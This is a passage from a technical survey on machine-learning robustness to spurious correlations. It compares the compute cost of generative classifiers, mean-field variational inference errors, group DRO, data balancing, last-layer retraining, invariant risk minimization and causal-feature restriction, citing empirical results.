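Training a generative classifier takes a manageable amount of computation. Li and colleagues needed two to three days on one graphics card. Classifying images with it is more demanding because the computation grows with the number of labels. Their diffusion classifier made 200 passes through the network for each image in a two-class task. On FMoW, which has 62 classes, it made 6,200 passes per image and then several hundred more for each of the five leading candidates.

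Chen and colleagues measured the computation per image on a task with 100 classes:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 4.1 |
| Autoregressive, with early elimination of unlikely classes | 89.3 | 4,649 |
| Diffusion | 90.3 | 415,056 |

The diffusion classifier needs about 100,000 times as much compute as ResNet-50. That might be acceptable for classifying a few hundred tissue slides a day, but hardly for moderating a busy website. A diffusion classifier is worth testing on a task with two classes, a plausible spurious feature and no group labels. For text, the evidence is too contradictory to justify preferring a generative classifier in advance.

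### The mean-field error

A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its parameters, called the posterior, which describes what the data leave uncertain. Computing it exactly is usually impossible for large models. Variational inference replaces the posterior p with the closest member q of a simpler family, where "closest" means the smallest value of

KL(q‖p) = average over q of log(q/p).

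The most common simple family is the mean-field family, in which all parameters are independent. When the posterior is Gaussian, the resulting error has an exact formula.

Take two parameters with means of zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) · [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1],

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². If q has variances s₁ and s₂ and no correlation, then

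KL(q‖p) = ½[(s₁ + s₂)/0.19 − ln s₁ − ln s₂] + constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to s₁ to zero gives 1/0.19 = 1/s₁, so s₁ = 0.19, and likewise for s₂. The approximation therefore gives each parameter a variance of 0.19 instead of the true value of 1. This is the variance one parameter would have if the other were known. A 95% interval based on this variance contains the parameter only 61% of the time.

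Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that for any Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ, mean-field inference gives parameter i a variance of 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, which is never larger than the true variance. The error grows with the correlation and with the number of correlated parameters. For ten parameters with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the reported variance is 0.11 times the true one. The formula applies widely because posteriors tend to become roughly Gaussian as data accumulate, as *Beyond prediction* (2015) points out. In Margossian and Saul's non-Gaussian examples, mean-field inference understated the variance on average but not for every parameter. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) identifies conditions, amounting to weak overall coupling between the coefficients, under which mean-field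 inference recovers the variances correctly.

### Overconfidence where features conflict

Spurious features create exactly the strong coupling that causes trouble. If a core and a spurious feature nearly always agree in training, the data determine the sum of their weights much better than how it divides between them. The two weights then have a strong negative correlation. With a correlation of −0.9 and variances of 1, mean-field inference again reports 0.19 for each, and the uncertainty in the model's score depends on the input:

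| Input | True variance of the score | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Features agree (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Features conflict (1, −1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The mean-field approximation overestimates the variance of predictions for ordinary examples and greatly underestimates it for exceptions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear regression with a prior that treats all directions alike. Averaged over inputs distributed like the training data, the mean-field variance of the prediction is at least as large as the true variance, but it can be much too small in directions where the training data vary little. *Metric Gaussian Variational Inference* (2019) describes a similar pattern in a model of event rates, where a mean-field method overestimated the variance in regions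 with plenty of data and severely underestimated it where the true uncertainty was large.

Adjusting a model using held-out data can make some of its errors worse. If the model's variances are too large on that data, a developer can multiply them by a constant below 1, a correction that researchers call a cold posterior. In the example, a factor of 0.53 makes the variance right when the features agree, but reduces it to 0.2, a nineteenth of the true value, when they conflict. On standard regression data sets, Odgers and colleagues found that the best factor was below 1 for data like the training data. It was always higher for shifted data, and often above 1. They have only preliminary evidence for neural networks.

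Whether these errors matter depends on how the developer uses the model. In the Gaussian case the mean-field approximation has the correct mean, so it doesn't affect decisions based only on the best estimate, but it may change decisions that depend on uncertainty. Suppose that, as a safe-fail mechanism, a classifier passes a case to a person whenever the standard deviation of its score exceeds 1. When features conflict, as they do for a waterbird on land, the true standard deviation is 1.95 but the mean-field value is 0.62, so the classifier decides alone in the kind of case the developer wanted a person to handle.

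Thompson sampling chooses repeatedly between actions with unknown rewards by drawing parameters from the posterior and taking the action that would be best if they were correct. If the posterior is too narrow, the system may abandon a good action after a few unlucky results. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that even a small constant error in the posterior can lead to losses that grow in proportion to time, because the system explores too little or too much. Forcing a little exploration fixes some of these cases. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) proves that keeping only one of KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) small does not rule out such losses, but that a suitable algorithm can avoid them when both are bounded. The failures in that proof are worst cases and may not be typical.

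The mean-field error is unusual among known failure modes because a developer can calculate its size as well as its direction. The calculation requires the posterior correlations, which mean-field inference does not provide. In linear regression with known noise, these correlations depend only on the inputs and the prior, so the developer can calculate them before collecting any labels.

### What the alternatives cost and how they fail

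A full-covariance Gaussian approximation keeps the correlations between parameters and is exact when the posterior is Gaussian. In a correlated example in *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), it came very close to the posterior after 10,000 iterations, while the mean-field version never captured the correlation. It is hard to scale because a model with P parameters has P(P + 1)/2 variances and covariances, about 500,000 for 1,000 parameters and more than 300 trillion for a ResNet-50. A single Gaussian also has only one peak, so if one set of weights fits the training data by using the bird and a distant set fits by using the background, minimizing KL(q‖p) tends to select one and assign it high confidence.

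Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It moves randomly through parameter space, under rules which ensure that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The points it visits serve as samples. Many versions have to process the entire training set at every step, so developers rarely use them for large networks.

Sampling is slower when parameters are correlated. Gibbs sampling, a simple form of MCMC, redraws one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. With two Gaussian parameters and a correlation of 0.9, each round keeps on average 0.9², or 81%, of a parameter's previous deviation from its mean. 1,000 rounds then give about as much information about that mean as 105 independent samples, or 10 if the correlation is 0.99. Unlike the mean-field error, the resulting error shrinks with more rounds, and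 a developer can detect it by measuring how similar successive samples are.

Separate peaks are more dangerous. Suppose a parameter's posterior consists of two equal bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5 and 5. The true mean is 0 and the true variance is 26. Halfway between the peaks, the density is less than a hundred-thousandth of its height at either one, so a chain that takes small steps may stay on one side for the whole run. If it stays on the left, its samples give a mean near −5 and a variance near 1, with no visible sign of a problem. Starting several chains in different places exposes the problem only if they settle on different peaks. A developer who suspects a particular spurious feature can make this more likely by starting one chain from a model that uses only that feature and another from a model trained without it.

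## Training methods that use labelled groups or environments

Some training methods use labels that sort the training examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, or into environments. Environments are separate sources of data, such as hospitals, in which a spurious association may differ in strength. These methods require some knowledge of which feature is spurious, whereas a developer can change the loss, the optimizer or the inference mechanism without it. Researchers designed the label-based methods specifically to stop models relying on spurious features, so they are the natural candidates for the better alternative that the third premise requires.

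### Group distributionally robust optimization

Where ERM minimizes the average loss over all examples, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Suppose that one Waterbirds model relies on the background and has a loss of 0.05 on the two large groups and 2 on the two small ones, while another relies on the bird and has a loss of 0.2 on every group. The first model has the lower average loss, about 0.15, so ERM selects it. Group DRO compares 2 with 0.2 and selects the second. No mixture of the groups can have a higher loss than the worst group, so the objective also limits the damage from any change in the groups' proportions. In engineering terms it provides a safety reserve.

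Sagawa and colleagues developed a practical algorithm for training on this objective, which keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore have more effect on the model's updates. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary gradient descent, and the finished model does not need an image's group label to make a prediction.

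The new objective did not help much by itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), first for models trained until they fitted the data, then for models stopped early.

| Data set | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

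A large network that fits every training example has a training loss near zero on every group, so it is close to optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Early stopping prevents this perfect fit, so training has to trade off loss between groups, and ERM favours the large ones. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image data sets. Group DRO with early stopping had an average accuracy about 1 to 4 points lower than fully trained ERM.

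Models also tend to have a higher loss on new data from small groups than on the training data from those groups. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant, makes training concentrate more on small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% for models with the strong penalty, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

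Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups that the developer has listed. It also assumes that the training examples in each group represent that group, which is doubtful for 56 waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed the split between training and test data so that the minority group looked different in the two. Existing robust methods performed very poorly under this shift. The paper's extension of group DRO, which also prepares the model for shifts within each group, did much better. It allows for larger shifts in smaller groups, in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, so on Waterbirds the allowance for the smallest group is nearly eight times that for the largest.

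### Balancing the data

A simpler remedy is to make the groups equal in size, which removes the correlation between background and label. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws those from small groups more often.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared both with more complicated methods. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and data set, trained each five times, and used group labels in the validation data to pick the best. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in percent. Class reweighting balances only the labels, such as waterbird and landbird. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got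 wrong.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
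| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. Just 7% of its training pairs contain one of the spurious negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild association. Subsampling keeps only 4% of the data, and losing so much information may cancel the benefit of balancing.

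They nevertheless recommend trying subsampling first. It was about seven times faster per pass than group DRO, and it depended less on careful tuning. When they considered only models without early stopping or a strong parameter penalty, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. This fits the theory for linear classifiers, in which removing examples can change the max-margin solution but reweighting them cannot.

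The ERM row's figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are far above those Sagawa and colleagues measured earlier for fully trained ERM, so using group labels to choose the settings closed most of the gap to group DRO. Group labels were more useful for selecting a model than for training it. Class reweighting, which used them only for selection, averaged 76.2%. Group subsampling averaged 68.4% when Idrissi and colleagues used the labels only in training and selected the model by average accuracy.

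### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining leaves most of an ERM model unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it after finding that networks that misclassify birds because of their backgrounds have usually still learned to recognize the birds themselves. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7% for the network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images, and from 38.4% to 94% for the network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the bird. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

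Their method first trains a network by ERM on all the data. It then freezes the earlier layers and uses logistic regression to refit the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. The last layer is a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, so the refit can reduce the weight on background features and increase the weight on bird features. This works well on Waterbirds partly because the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Only the small set needs group labels, and the refit takes minutes even for a large image model.

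The method fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images that joined an easy spurious digit to a harder core picture. Even when the digit matched the label in every training image, and worst-group accuracy was 0%, the last hidden layer held enough information to classify coats and dresses well. For cars and trucks, the hardest pictures, this was true only if the digit didn't match the label in some training images. Holstege and colleagues add that whitening the features before the refit can improve the result.

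### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not need anyone to name the spurious feature. It needs data from several environments and a label for the environment of each example. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it in 2019 on the idea that a core feature predicts the label in the same way everywhere, while a spurious feature does not. IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w on top of it. If R_e(w, Φ) is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

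minimize Σ R_e(w, Φ) over all environments e, subject to: w minimizes R_e(·, Φ) in every environment e.

The constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment. Suppose a digit's shape matches its label in 75% of images in each of two environments, while its colour matches in 80% of images in the first and 90% in the second. ERM on the pooled data would rely mostly on colour. But colour should contribute ln 4 (1.39) to the log-odds in the first environment and ln 9 (2.20) in the second, so no single weight on colour is optimal in both. Shape should contribute ln 3 (1.10) in both. A representation that contains only shape therefore satisfies the constraint, while one that contains both features separately does not.

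The constraint is too hard to enforce exactly in a neural network, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The usual version replaces it with a penalty,

Σ [R_e(w, Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w, Φ)‖²],

where ∇_w R_e is the slope of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights. If w is optimal in environment e, the slope there is zero.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds. In their model, the core features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The other features follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label and the environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, then, barring unusual coincidences, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than environment-dependent features. With fewer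 environments, the best solution under the IRM objective relies on environment-dependent features, even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose two such features each have a variance of 1. Their centres for the positive class are (1, 3) in one environment and (2, 1) in the other, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Neither feature is stable, but twice the first plus the second is centred at 5 in both environments, so the same weight on this combination is optimal in both and the constraint cannot rule it out. In a new environment where the positive class is centred at (−1, −1), the combination is centred at −3 and points to the wrong class. Data from that third environment would have exposed the problem. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each feature adds one unknown.

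This condition is hard to meet with real data. The Camelyon tissue images come from three training hospitals, which would be enough only if the hospitals differed in at most two features. Differences between their scanners alone could easily exceed that.

For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on nearly all the training data, but behaves like an ERM predictor in environments far enough from the training ones. Its IRM penalty is almost zero, so it scores almost the same on the IRM objective as a predictor that always uses only core features. If the environment-dependent correlations reverse after deployment, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. They prove that this predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

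*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the penalized version of IRM can miss the invariant solution even on simple problems modelled on the examples that originally motivated the method, and can then generalize worse than ERM. The penalized version is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. Researchers have since proposed many variants, including some that infer the environments from auxiliary information, as *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes.

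### Early comparisons with well-tuned ERM

If balanced data and careful tuning make ERM competitive, the choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) provide the best-known evidence for this objection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image data sets. They trained each method on several environments and tested it on a new one. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the new environment for three ways of choosing a model's settings. The strongest alternatives to ERM, CORAL and MMD, encourage a network's internal features to have similar distributions in all environments.

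| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Data from the new environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by more than a point. Group DRO used environments as its groups here, which help less than labels for the spurious feature. ERM also beat other researchers' published results for specialized methods, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more varied training images and more thorough tuning.

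Colored MNIST is the most relevant of the seven data sets for spurious associations, but its result is hidden in the average. Its relation between colour and label changes from one environment to another. In the other six, according to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the images change but the relation between image and label probably does not. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when settings were chosen using data from the new environment. When they were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM could thus reduce the dependence on colour, but choosing settings by ordinary validation led to ones that kept it.

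*Change is Hard* made a broader comparison in 2023, with 20 algorithms, 12 data sets and more than 10,000 models. It distinguished spurious correlation from rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes missing from the training data. Existing algorithms improved on ERM for only some of these problems. Higher worst-group accuracy could also come with lower scores on other measures, such as worst-case precision, the lowest share of correct predictions for any predicted class. For example, a medical classifier that catches more cases in a neglected group may also raise more false alarms.

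These ties count against the third premise, but they do not establish that ERM is safe or weaken the case against it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM's accuracy in new environments is as good as possible or "simply as bad as every other alternative". On Colored MNIST, after ordinary validation, ERM and the methods that tied with it were all barely better than guessing, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer any of them.

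### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, both the data and the algorithm mattered. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, trained several methods on two versions of each of three data sets. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the first version had a strong spurious association, and they removed the shared bias in the second. For Colored MNIST, the training environments were alike in the first version and very different in the second. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

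| Data set | ERM, first version | IRM, first version | Group DRO, first version | ERM, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 | 61 | – | 76 |
| CelebA | 76 | 82 | 85 | 89 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

ERM on the better data beat every alternative on the worse data. Changing the data improved ERM by 13 to 22 points, while changing the algorithm improved results by at most 11 points. The algorithm still mattered on the better data, where IRM reached 84% on Colored MNIST and group DRO reached 87% on Waterbirds.

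Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also found that the two approaches work best together. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays when the diagnosis was correlated with the patient's sex. They oversampled the rare combinations of diagnosis and sex, and trained networks to keep information about each in a separate part of their internal representation. The best combined models were more robust than models with rebalancing alone, and took a similar amount of computation. This comparison covers only three data sets, but unlike most of DomainBed, it tests known spurious features.

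Selecting the training data can itself depend on a learning algorithm, though. Fazla and Hashemi trained an ordinary ERM model on a selected tenth of the Waterbirds images, which raised worst-group accuracy by about 11 points over standard ERM and beat specialized methods, without any group labels. To select the images, they first trained one network to learn the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first had missed. This selection relies on a known failure mode, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first.

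### How much the environments must differ

Zhou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why methods like IRM help on some data but not on others. They measure the diversity of the environments with a quantity γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the average value of any spurious feature. If the averages depend on the core features, they compare environments at the same core values. On Colored MNIST, they varied γ by changing the difference between environments in how often the colour contradicts the label. If it does so in 10% of images in one environment and 50% in another, the difference is 0.4.

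If γ is zero, the data may contain nothing that distinguishes core features from spurious ones. When colour matches the label in 90% of images in every environment, colour is as stable as shape, and collecting more images won't change that. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a linear model with normally distributed features in which the environments differ only in how the label affects the spurious features. γ was zero in the first version of Colored MNIST, so IRM's 7-point lead over ERM there can't come from detecting a difference between environments. The penalty may have helped only as regularization.

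If γ is positive, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the number of features, k the number of core dimensions and E the number of environments. Well below this threshold, no method can reliably find the core features. Halving γ quadruples the amount of data required, and reducing it from 0.4 to 0.1 multiplies the amount by 16. Multiplying the formula by E gives the total number of examples, in which E no longer appears. Extra environments that closely resemble the existing ones are therefore of little use.

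The formula also assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction. A large difference in one spurious feature gives a large γ but does not help identify a second spurious feature that never changes. To guarantee variation in every direction, Zhou and colleagues use a condition that requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM.

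Their experiments on Colored MNIST with γ = 0.4 show the effect of sample size. The table gives percentage accuracy on shifted data. Colour suppression uses prior knowledge that colour is the spurious feature and trains the network to ignore it. The last row is for a model given only grey images.

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0 | 90.0 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 91.0 |
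| Colour suppression | 74.5 | 91.5 |
| Grey images | 82.0 | 93.0 |

IRM gained 3 points over ERM with 500 images and 1 point with 2,000. Removing the colour beforehand gained 13 points with 500 images and 3 with 2,000. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that part of that advantage may come from the simpler input, but knowing what to remove helped much more than inferring it from environments when data were scarce.

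A developer can estimate how much the training environments differ before choosing IRM. Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ERM model and measuring how strongly each of its internal features correlates with the label in each environment. The developer then takes the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlation, and finds the median across features. This median was 0.12 for Colored MNIST with identical environments and 0.45 with very different ones. A low value is a reason to look for more varied sources of data. The median could miss a single spurious feature whose correlation varies if hundreds of others are stable, so a developer should also look at the largest differences.

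### A computational barrier

Even sufficiently diverse data may not be enough in practice, because the search for the core features can take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a single core direction predicts the label, the environments differ enough to identify it, and an exhaustive search would find it from a manageable number of examples. Choosing 4 core features out of 20 means checking 4,845 combinations, but choosing 20 out of 1,000 means checking more than 10⁴¹. In simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

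Zhou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the constructed problems in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) if it is hard to find a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label. This assumption resembles the one made about the planted clique problem, in which an algorithm has to find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe that this is infeasible for small groups, but nobody has proved it, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from the hardness of planted clique.

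The result concerns the worst cases, and many real problems have structure that makes them easier. Zhou and colleagues argue that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are easier in this way because each has a simple spurious feature whose correlation with the label shifts strongly. Subtler shifts in many features at once, as in much of DomainBed, may be harder. These methods may therefore be less reliable on tasks with less obvious spurious features than their success on the standard benchmarks suggests.

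### When a better alternative exists

The third premise, that an available alternative avoids the failure without introducing a worse one, is well supported for tasks where the developer knows the spurious feature and can label it. Group subsampling, group DRO and last-layer retraining all reduce the model's dependence on that feature, though they usually lower average accuracy by a few points. None removes that dependence completely or protects against spurious features the developer has not labelled. The choice among them depends mainly on the data. Subsampling is a sensible first attempt if it leaves enough examples, and group DRO is worth the extra tuning when the spurious feature appears in only a small part of the data, as in MultiNLI.

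The case for these methods is much weaker when only environment labels are available. IRM can help when the environments differ strongly in a few spurious features, but it can also do worse than ERM, and ordinary validation may select a model that still uses the spurious feature. A hospital with only its own records has a single environment, so it can't use these invariance methods to identify which associations will fail elsewhere. It would need records from other hospitals, or causal knowledge about which features to exclude.

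## Restricting a model to causal features

If a hospital's doctors know what causes an outcome, the hospital could train a model on those causes alone, even with records from a single site. The reason to do this is that causes produce the outcome through a mechanism that tends to work the same way everywhere, while other associations depend on local circumstances. If the mechanism stays the same and the other associations can change by any amount, a model that uses only the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error.

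### The worst-case guarantee

Let C be the direct causes of an outcome Y, and let X be the other features. Let 𝒫 be the set of all distributions that can arise when something disturbs the features but leaves the mechanism behind Y alone. The causal predictor, which returns the average of Y for given values of C, minimizes

max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(C, X))²]

among all functions f of the features. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, restate this result from earlier work and list what it requires. The data must include every direct cause. No hidden variable may influence both the causes and the outcome, and chance must enter the outcome as an added noise term. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, and 𝒫 includes enormous changes to the non-causal features. If the real changes are mild, another predictor may do better.

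An example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows how much depends on these conditions. A disease score Y has two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, X₃ = Y + U₃, X₄ = Y + U₄,

where every noise term and both causes have a variance of 1. At a new site, both causes and the symptom X₃ are higher by an amount t, while X₄ behaves as before. The table gives the expected squared error at the new site for linear models trained at the old one.

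| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The model with both causes has the same error at every shift, but the model with all four features has lower error until t reaches about 2.4. A developer who knew that X₄ was stable could do better than the causal model at every t. A model with only one of the two causes does worse than the four-feature model at every shift. The guarantee therefore does not cover a model that contains only some of the causes, which is what a developer usually has.

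### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tables of real data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each table covered several domains, such as states or hospitals, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in another.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected the feature. The wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the label, even if the label might also affect them. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people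 a reason to change their habits. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes them.

The conservative rule excluded doubtful features but left few features to use. It selected 4 of 25 features for diabetes, 8 of 54 for voting, and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital.

They then trained about 42,000 models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. Models restricted to arguably causal features came next, and those restricted to causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

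Using only causal features lowered accuracy without making it more stable between domains. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains when the model used all features. The drop was smaller with causal features only in the task of predicting death in hospital, because the model always predicted the majority label.

Most surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Models trained on the anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

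Since the sorting surely contained mistakes, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing single causal features and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't support restricting models to causal features.

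Nastl and Hardt conclude that tables like these seldom meet the theorem's assumptions, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. They point out that social scientists would not expect the assumptions to hold. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

### Why the causal features did worse

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by examining how far each feature's relation to the label differed between domains. They used three data sets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model (income, public health insurance and voting). The relation hardly changed for many non-causal features, but it changed a great deal for several features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income data. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl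 and Hardt either misclassified these features or were missing variables that confound them. In either case, the full feature set contained stable signals that the causal set lacked, so its success was to be expected.

They also constructed a case in which the causal model wins. The label is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r holds the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 in use, the model with all features is better. If s is −1, the causal model is better. When x and r are independent, the crossover is easy to find. The extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the full model and to s² for the causal one, so the full model is ahead until the link has lost half its strength. The exact threshold is particular to this equation, in which r is "non-causal" only by stipulation. But it illustrates why a link that merely weakens a little is usually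 worth keeping.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) also gives missing variables as the explanation. Suppose that a state's economic policy affects both household income and who receives food stamps, but the data do not record the policy. The relation between income and food stamps then differs between states, even though income is a genuine cause. A non-causal feature that reflects the policy can serve as a proxy for it, and adding such proxies lowered the error in the paper's simulations.

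To test this on real data, they enlarged the feature set step by step and tracked several quantities from information theory, including conditional informativeness and concept shift. Conditional informativeness is the information the features carry about the label within an environment. Concept shift is the information the environment still adds about the label once the features are known. A quantity's sign consistency score is the share of cases in which it moved in the helpful direction when accuracy improved. For boosted trees, both quantities scored 0.89.

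These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Adding features can never reduce the information that the features together contain about the label, so informativeness should tend to rise whether or not the theory is right. Concept shift cannot exceed 1 because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, but the reported values for seven of the eight data sets are between 1.88 and 2.13.

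The accuracy figures in the conference version are more useful. They are average percentages in the new domain:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation (a relative of IRM) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain came from adding the plausible causes. Adding the remaining features made little difference to boosted trees and made three of the five methods slightly worse. The evidence is therefore strong against a strict causal filter, which discards real causes along with doubtful ones, but much weaker that clearly non-causal features help.

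### Learning when to keep a proxy

If a proxy helps under some shifts and hurts under others, a developer might automate the choice of whether to use it in each new environment. Zuo and Wang propose a method that first fits one predictor for every candidate set of features, using the pooled training data. It then summarizes each training environment by the means, spreads and correlations of its features, and learns a rule that maps this summary to the feature set with the lowest error there. Applying the rule to a new environment requires only unlabelled data.

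Their running example has two causes, of which only C₂ is recorded:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

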